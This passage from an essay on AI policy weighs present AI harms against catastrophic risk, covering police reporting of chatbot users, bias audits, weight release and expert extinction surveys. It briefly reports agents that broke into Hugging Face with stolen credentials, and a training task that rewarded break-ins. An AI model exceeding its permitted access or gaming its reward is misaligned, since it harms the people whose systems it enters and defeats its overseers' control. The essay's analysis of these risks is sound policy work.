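How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the company does next. If the chatbot only refuses to answer, a student goes without an answer and nobody needs to read the conversation. If the company reports every flagged user to the police, the police will investigate about 100 innocent people for each dangerous one. So a filter could be acceptable for refusing requests but not for reporting users.

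Monitoring for loss of control raises fewer privacy problems while the agents are still in a laboratory, since the monitors mostly read what the agents write. Once customers connect an agent to their email, its logs contain their correspondence, and monitoring again conflicts with privacy.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user for misuse that might involve violence. OpenAI banned her but didn't tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

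OpenAI says it tries not to report people too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. The privacy expert Sharon Bauer told SeekYourSounds that Canadian law does allow a company to disclose personal information without consent when there is an imminent risk of serious bodily harm. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI described a similar test for its reviewers, who could report a user they judged to be an imminent threat to others.

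Companies that report a danger only once it is imminent protect privacy, but they could easily report a biological attack too late, since one might need months of laboratory work. Under a looser test, they would report more attackers in time, along with many more people who would never have hurt anyone.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was open to some reporting. He said companies can protect people from imminent harm in a way that respects privacy and "includes appropriate thresholds", according to Global News. He also asked what duty companies should have to tell the authorities about risks, a question he thought Parliament might take up. British Columbia's commissioner is investigating the case, and in October OpenAI challenged an order to hand over documents, according to the commissioner's office (OIPC BC).

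After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that under its new rules it would report such conversations. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, wants enforceable duties because the company had not yet explained how it would carry out its promises. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many users it flagged, how many conversations human reviewers read and how many referrals turned out to be justified.

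Anthropic also reports users to the police. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", which covers more than imminent violence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, the company told police in September about a woman who had written that she would attack a sheriff's office. She now faces a felony charge over words she described as a diary. In August, Anthropic reported a man who had threatened its chief executive and said he had bought a rifle, but police didn't arrest him.

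Lawsuits may push companies to report more. British Columbia and the family of a 12-year-old girl wounded at Tumbler Ridge have both sued OpenAI. If companies can lose such cases for not reporting but face no penalty for needless reports, they have a reason to report whenever they are in doubt. A law on reporting would need penalties for careless reports too.

Governments also request stored conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 75 official requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026. That is still a small number, but conversations that a company keeps to find attackers would also be useful to a government that wants to find its critics.

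Users should at least know that other people may read what they write. OpenAI pays contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She notes that a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court requires the company that collects the data to inform users. The Canadian commissioners got OpenAI to promise to notify people who use ChatGPT without signing in that their chats may be reviewed and used for training.

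### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To check whether its software treats ethnic minorities fairly, a bank has to know which applicants belong to them. EU law generally forbids using sensitive data such as health and ethnic origin. The AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could use these data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to all AI systems and models and to the organisations that use them, and relaxing the requirement from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

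In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection bodies supported a wider exception in principle, because undetected bias may harm more people than the test does, and because no list of high-risk systems can include every system that causes serious harm. But outside the high-risk category, they wanted to allow the exception only where the possible effects of bias are serious enough to justify using such data. They also wanted to keep the word "strictly", as the final law does, and asked lawmakers to give examples of systems that would qualify.

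A company can reduce the harm to privacy by giving the ethnic data to an independent auditor, who matches them to the software's decisions, returns only the success rate for each group and deletes the file. Tests with invented applicants use no real person's data, but they detect only the kinds of bias that the testers thought of. This conflict is between measures against two present harms, and it would exist without any concern about extinction.

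### Identity checks

If OpenAI had reliably checked its users' identities, the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have found it harder to return after her ban. Such checks could also let a company limit detailed virology help to people at recognised laboratories, and keep children away from software that generates sexual images. Rijo reports that OpenAI will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent, which requires a way to tell which users are teenagers.

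A company that checks passports creates a store of documents that thieves could steal. People may stop asking about an abortion or an abusive partner if their name is attached to the question. Identity checks can also discriminate, since people without identity papers lose access, and software that estimates age from a face may make more mistakes with some groups than with others.

Checking customers' identity does little to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already inside OpenAI's systems and got in with other people's credentials, so a passport check on customers wouldn't have stopped them. Checking identity for a few dangerous abilities therefore makes more sense than checking it for every conversation. For age limits, a separate service could confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on their name.

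### Releasing a model's weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately. A hospital can then use it without sending patients' records to a technology company. Researchers can also examine it. Bone and colleagues could trace age bias through the stages of one model family's training only because its developer had released the intermediate versions. Open release also makes it harder for one company or government to control the technology, which matters to people who fear a permanent dictatorship.

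Because no provider sees the conversation, an attacker gets the same privacy as the patient. Users can train a released model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone finds that it has a dangerous ability or has memorised a person's address. Victims of fake sexual images also have no single company to ask for a fix.

Much depends on what the model can do. Publishing a small model that adds little to what is already available carries little risk and gives auditors something to study. Mistakenly publishing a model that might significantly help someone make a biological weapon could do great harm and would be impossible to reverse. Developers could instead give outside researchers supervised access to such a model, but the hospital would still have to trust the developer with its records.

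### Would ordinary care be enough?

Some critics think the debate about superintelligence is unnecessary because AI becomes dangerous only through human failings. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean limited knowledge, bad judgement and vices such as recklessness, in organisations as well as in individuals. Slightly condensed, their reconstruction runs:

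1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. People can therefore reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. If so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this argument, since people had left credentials exposed and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after an alert. A company that protects its credentials hinders both thieves who want customers' data and agents that exceed their limits.

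Swoboda and colleagues accept that this kind of care matters, but they don't think it makes research on takeover scenarios unnecessary. People may need that research to find out which failings are dangerous. For example, OpenAI wouldn't have discovered that one of its training tasks was rewarding break-ins just by following general advice to be careful.

They also doubt the first premise. Many researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results, and AI systems might make some of the discoveries themselves. A defender of the premise can reply that failing to coordinate, or leaving too much to an AI, is also a human frailty. But if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the premise becomes trivially true and is no longer any use in deciding what to do.

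Another objection is that humanity may get only one chance to handle a superintelligence correctly, whereas with most technologies people learn from accidents. The strength of this objection depends on whether AI will improve suddenly, which is disputed.

Finally, measures to guard against human frailty may fail because frail people would have to carry them out. Swoboda and colleagues note that experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so much that at least one group must be fundamentally wrong. They suggest that more drastic steps may therefore be necessary. But a government that can't manage AI sensibly may also be careless with a system that reads everybody's conversations.

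### What someone unsure about extinction can support

Someone undecided about the risk of extinction has good reason to support audits with real access, reports of near misses, protection for whistleblowers on either kind of harm, and better security for credentials and logs. These measures would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were zero, because they help prevent or expose leaks, unfair decisions and break-ins. The same is true of liability, provided that companies are also liable for needless reports to the police.

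There is also a good case for making chatbots refuse a narrow range of requests about biological weapons, because a mistaken refusal does limited damage. Reporting users to the police should require a much higher standard of evidence, a decision by a person, and published figures on how often mistakes happen. Identity checks are easier to defend for people seeking specialised biological help than for all users.

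It makes sense to test the most capable models before releasing their weights, since a developer who waits can still release them later but can't take them back once they are out. A permanent ban on open models is much harder to justify to someone who is unsure, because it would certainly and permanently harm privacy and outside research.

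## How should an uncertain catastrophe be weighed against certain harms?

A regulator with money for one more team may have to choose between helping people whom AI systems already harm and preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. Knowing how likely the catastrophe is would help, but when researchers ask AI experts, their answers range from 0% to 100%.

### What the surveys measure

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers therefore combine the risk of extinction with the risk that people survive but permanently lose power.

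*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in the 2023 round, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

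AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. The survey also probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. All the answers predate the break-ins of 2026. A more recent Cybernews poll, from October 2026 and described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, had only 103 respondents. Almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, though "major risk" could mean much less than extinction.

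Researchers' estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, twice that of the general question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, but the most likely explanation is that a named cause is easier to imagine.

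Forecasts of dates are just as unstable. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to beat people at every task, and their answers implied a date 17 years away. They asked others how likely this was by particular years, and those answers implied a date 34 years away.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly different version of the question, but people who attend such an event are usually already interested in the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the question. Their figure matches the latest survey median but does not independently confirm it, because the models learn from text in which people discuss such estimates.

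### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on AI, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with statements instead of giving probabilities, and their answers formed two clusters. One cluster sees AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and the other sees it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Yet 77% of participants, including some of the 43% who thought people overstate catastrophic risks, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

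Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship that funded the study. Reading a short text about AI barely changed participants' views, whichever text Field gave them.

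Estimates by prominent individuals vary widely, starting at Jensen Huang's "zero chance" by 2030. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people are answering different questions, so averaging their figures would be misleading.

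Irving's figure comes from a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. The makers of the series admit that they approached people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Forecasting tournaments at least give everyone the same question and a reason to think hard about it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022, in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates didn't converge after months of argument. Leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of all estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

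Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are higher when the word covers less severe harms. In June 2026, researchers at MIT published a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy and weapons, on the same scale. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. But the definition of catastrophic harm included a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, none of which is close to extinction.

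### Are the numbers any use?

In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, but nothing comparable to an AI catastrophe has happened before, and no theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a precise number does not make it more accurate.

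A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of them happens, we can't say who was right, because even the first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance of that result. Telling them apart would take many more events, and no one could learn from an extinction because no one would survive it.

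Huw Price replies to this kind of objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to draw on either. NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and Price says that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough judgements. A regulator that rejects all estimates and spends nothing on the danger is in effect estimating that the risk is negligible.

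This reply shows that decision-makers can't avoid judging the risk, but it gives them no reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend ignoring the risk either. They want policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

### The expected-value argument

Expected value multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. If *N* people are alive, *p* is the chance of extinction and *r* is the fraction of that chance that a measure removes, then

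expected lives saved = *N* × *p* × *r*

Suppose a measure removes a hundredth of the risk, so that a 1% chance becomes 0.99%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the results look like this:

| Chance of extinction | Who gives a similar figure | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Hubinger, for one decade | 8.2 million |
| 3% | Median expert in the 2022 tournament | 2.46 million |
| 1% | | 820,000 |
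| 0.38% | Median superforecaster | about 312,000 |
| 1 in a million | The lowest tournament estimates above zero | 82 |

If the probability of catastrophe is one in a million rather than 1%, the benefit falls from 820,000 lives to 82. The conclusion therefore depends on that probability and on *r*, and nobody can measure either.

Uncertainty about *p* gives the sceptic limited support. Someone who thinks that one in a million is probably right, but gives the 1% figure a one-in-ten chance, should use the weighted average, about 0.1%, which still gives 82,000 lives. The figure falls to 82 only if the sceptic is almost certain that the higher estimates are wrong.

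### One regulator, one budget

Suppose a national AI regulator has €10 million left for next year. It could hire auditors to check hiring software and make websites take down fake sexual images, sparing 20,000 people an unfair rejection and removing 5,000 images. Or it could hire inspectors to check whether AI companies can contain and stop their agents. One small team is unlikely to remove a hundredth of a worldwide risk, so suppose it removes a ten-thousandth. All these figures are invented.

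If the risk of extinction is 1%, the inspectors save 8,200 lives in expectation and look like a much better choice than the auditors. If the risk is one in a million, they save less than one life in expectation, and the auditors look better. The regulator must also decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death in order to compare the two, and people will disagree about that.

The regulator should also compare how much good the next euro would do in each team, as well as comparing the teams as a whole. The first inspector might read incident reports that no outsider has seen, while the twentieth mostly rereads them. Likewise, the first auditor can start with software that thousands of employers use, while the twentieth may be checking a product with a handful of customers. The regulator should therefore shift money between the teams until the last euro does equal good in both.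 Unless it is very confident about the risk, this will usually mean funding both teams. It should also check what others spend, because its money is needed less where they already spend a lot.

An extra euro might even do more good if spent outside AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He says that if people fear AI will help someone make a supervirus, the direct hazard is the virus, which might come a little later even without AI. He would therefore put more effort into public health and rules against making such viruses.

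This argument is strong for misuse, since better disease surveillance also helps against natural outbreaks. But a delay can also save lives if health agencies use it to prepare. The argument is weaker for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the hazard. Benthall would use social and complexity science to study that danger, including how people could cut off an AI's energy and components.

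### Precaution and the low bar

A regulator that distrusts probabilities can use the precautionary principle instead. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this principle would let the regulator require companies to show that their test environments are secure before they run dangerous tests. The companies would pay for most of the work, so the regulator could keep more of its €10 million for the auditors.

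A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence comes close to this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids everything, because doing nothing carries risks too. For example, a ban on advanced AI might delay treatments for people who are ill now. Precaution also applies to present harms. A regulator could forbid the sale of a hiring tool until its maker has tested it for age bias. The principle therefore supports checks on both advanced AI and hiring tools, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between them.

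Estimates of the risk from AI can be compared with ordinary safety limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public. Hubinger's estimate averages about 1% a year, a hundred times that limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit but still 50 times the level the Executive considers broadly acceptable. Even fairly sceptical estimates would therefore put AI in the range where British regulators expect the people responsible to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This conclusion doesn't depend on the highest estimates, though it does assume that such estimates are meaningful.

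Under Price's principle of "big bang, low bar", the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight, and he thinks the risk to the whole species should be lower still. But he doesn't say what corresponds to a flight, and one in 10 million per training run is a very different standard from one in 10 million per century.

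The principle is more convincing as a rule about whom to listen to. Price criticizes the *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering, and he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who want to set the danger aside. For the regulator, this means that somebody should be looking into the danger, but it doesn't determine how many inspectors that takes.

One of Price's illustrations also gives a reason to limit what the regulator may do. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Inspecting a company whose agents turn out to be harmless is like the doctors' false alarm. Reporting an innocent chatbot user to the police is more like a wrongful conviction, which is another reason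 to demand stronger evidence before making such a report, however large the feared disaster.

### Pascal's mugging

If tiny chances of vast losses count in full, anyone can win an argument by describing a large enough disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the offer seem worthwhile, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

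A regulator that reasoned like Pascal would spend its €10 million on whichever threat campaigners described as most terrible, however unlikely it was. Price answers that this problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is true of the probability of disaster, but the chance that the regulator's inspectors would prevent it is much smaller. In the example with a 1% risk, that chance is 1% of a ten-thousandth, or one in a million.

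The regulator could ignore any probability below some limit, but then it might reject a thousand measures one by one, each of which would remove a millionth of a risk, and so fail to remove a thousandth. People already guard against unlikely harms in ordinary life. Wearing a seat belt makes sense even though most seat belts never save anyone. But crash records show how well seat belts work, and measures against an AI catastrophe have no such record. A campaigner who wants money for them should therefore be able to say what inspectors would check and what result would show that the inspections are a waste of time.

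### Do future generations count?

All the figures so far count only people alive today. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. If those lives count as much as present ones, then even if the risk of extinction is only one in a million, a measure that removes a ten-thousandth of that risk has an expected gain of a million lives. No hiring audit could have an expected gain that large, and the problem of Pascal's mugging becomes much worse.

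Some philosophers reject the calculation because they think an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who never exists can't miss anything. Others think that a world with many happy people is better than an empty one, so extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it causes. Philosophers have disputed this for decades without agreeing, so regulators have to make decisions without a settled answer.

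The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but thinks the usual sums exaggerate how much is at stake. Suppose each century has the same value *v* if humanity survives it, and the same risk *q* of ending humanity. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *q*) / *q*

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of humanity's future is only four centuries' worth, because humanity probably won't last long. If a measure removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and changes nothing later, the gain is *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

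We get astronomical value only if we assume that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Toby Ord and others expect a dangerous period followed by a safe one, and a well-behaved superintelligence might bring that about. Thorstad thinks they need much better arguments for this. He also objects that they often ignore other dangers that could end humanity later, and assume the population will be as large as resources allow.

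The case for concern about AI doesn't depend on winning this dispute if the danger falls within the next few decades. Hubinger is talking about the next decade, and Paul Christiano worries about the "very near term", as Chivers reports. Most of the victims would then be people already alive, like the 820,000 in the table. If the danger were 150 years away, almost nobody alive today would die from it, so the argument would rest on future people. Counting only the living also means counting what they would lose from a slowdown, such as medicines that arrive too late for them.

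### Rights and sums

Some harms may be wrong to accept even for a large total benefit. A woman whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her has a claim against them, and against a regulator legally required to handle her complaint. She can fairly object if officials tell her their money does more expected good elsewhere.

One way to respect such claims is to compare people one at a time, without adding up small benefits. In the example with a 1% risk, the inspectors lower each person's chance of dying by one in a million, about the risk of a car journey of a few hundred kilometres. An applicant whom an unfair program rejects everywhere has a much stronger claim than that, so the auditors come first even though the inspectors' benefits add up to more. But if the risk were 10% and the inspectors could remove a tenth of it, everyone's chance of dying would fall by one percentage point,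 and each person would have a strong claim to the inspection too.

Rights don't always favour the victims of present harms over people at risk of future ones. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier, and in 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to protect the people who lived there. A government that ignored solid warnings about AI might face a similar complaint. But the solidity of those warnings is much harder to judge than in Istanbul, where experts could point to the gas as evidence of the danger.

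Not all rights are absolute. European law allows governments to limit privacy if the limit is necessary and proportionate. A large danger can justify some intrusion, but only if the intrusion reduces the danger and no milder measure would be enough.

### Who bears the harm, and who decides?

Present harms fall unevenly. Women and girls suffer most from fake sexual images, and older applicants from age bias in hiring. Extinction would kill everyone, including people in countries that have no AI company and no influence over one. In both cases, the companies that create the danger earn the profits, and other people bear most of the harm.

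The people who supply the estimates are also unrepresentative of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the MIT study in full, found that 79% of the experts who gave their region were from North America or Europe, and two were from Africa. Expertise can justify a larger role in estimating a risk, but it doesn't give anyone a special right to decide how much risk others should accept.

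The AI Impacts survey shows how separate those two questions are. Portfolio reports that 34% of the researchers would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. And 83% thought false information made with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Many of the researchers evidently take a small chance of extinction seriously but worry more about other harms.

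For now, much of the decision lies with company staff who think the danger is real. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. That may be a good reason for him to stay, but the people whose lives are at risk haven't agreed to let company staff decide. Even some of those who run these companies don't think they should decide alone. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, asked the American government to coordinate a global slowdown, the Los Angeles Times reports.

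Elected governments have a better claim to decide, though public feeling can mislead them. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. This is usually taken as a warning against panic about AI, but it applies equally to discrimination, which officials may tolerate in software because they have long tolerated it in people.

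### Where the approaches agree

The approaches still support much the same first steps for the regulator with €10 million. It should keep enough auditors to handle the complaints it must by law, and pay for at least a few inspectors who can see how companies contain their agents. Expected value supports those first inspectors unless the regulator is almost certain that the risk is negligible. Precaution and Price's low bar support them too, and someone who puts rights first can accept them because inspecting a laboratory violates nobody's privacy.

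The approaches also favour learning more before anyone takes an irreversible step. If the inspectors published their findings, the next budget would depend less on guesswork. A long record of agents staying within their limits would be a reason to move money to the auditors, while repeated escapes that staff can't explain would be a reason to hire more inspectors and make the companies pay for them.
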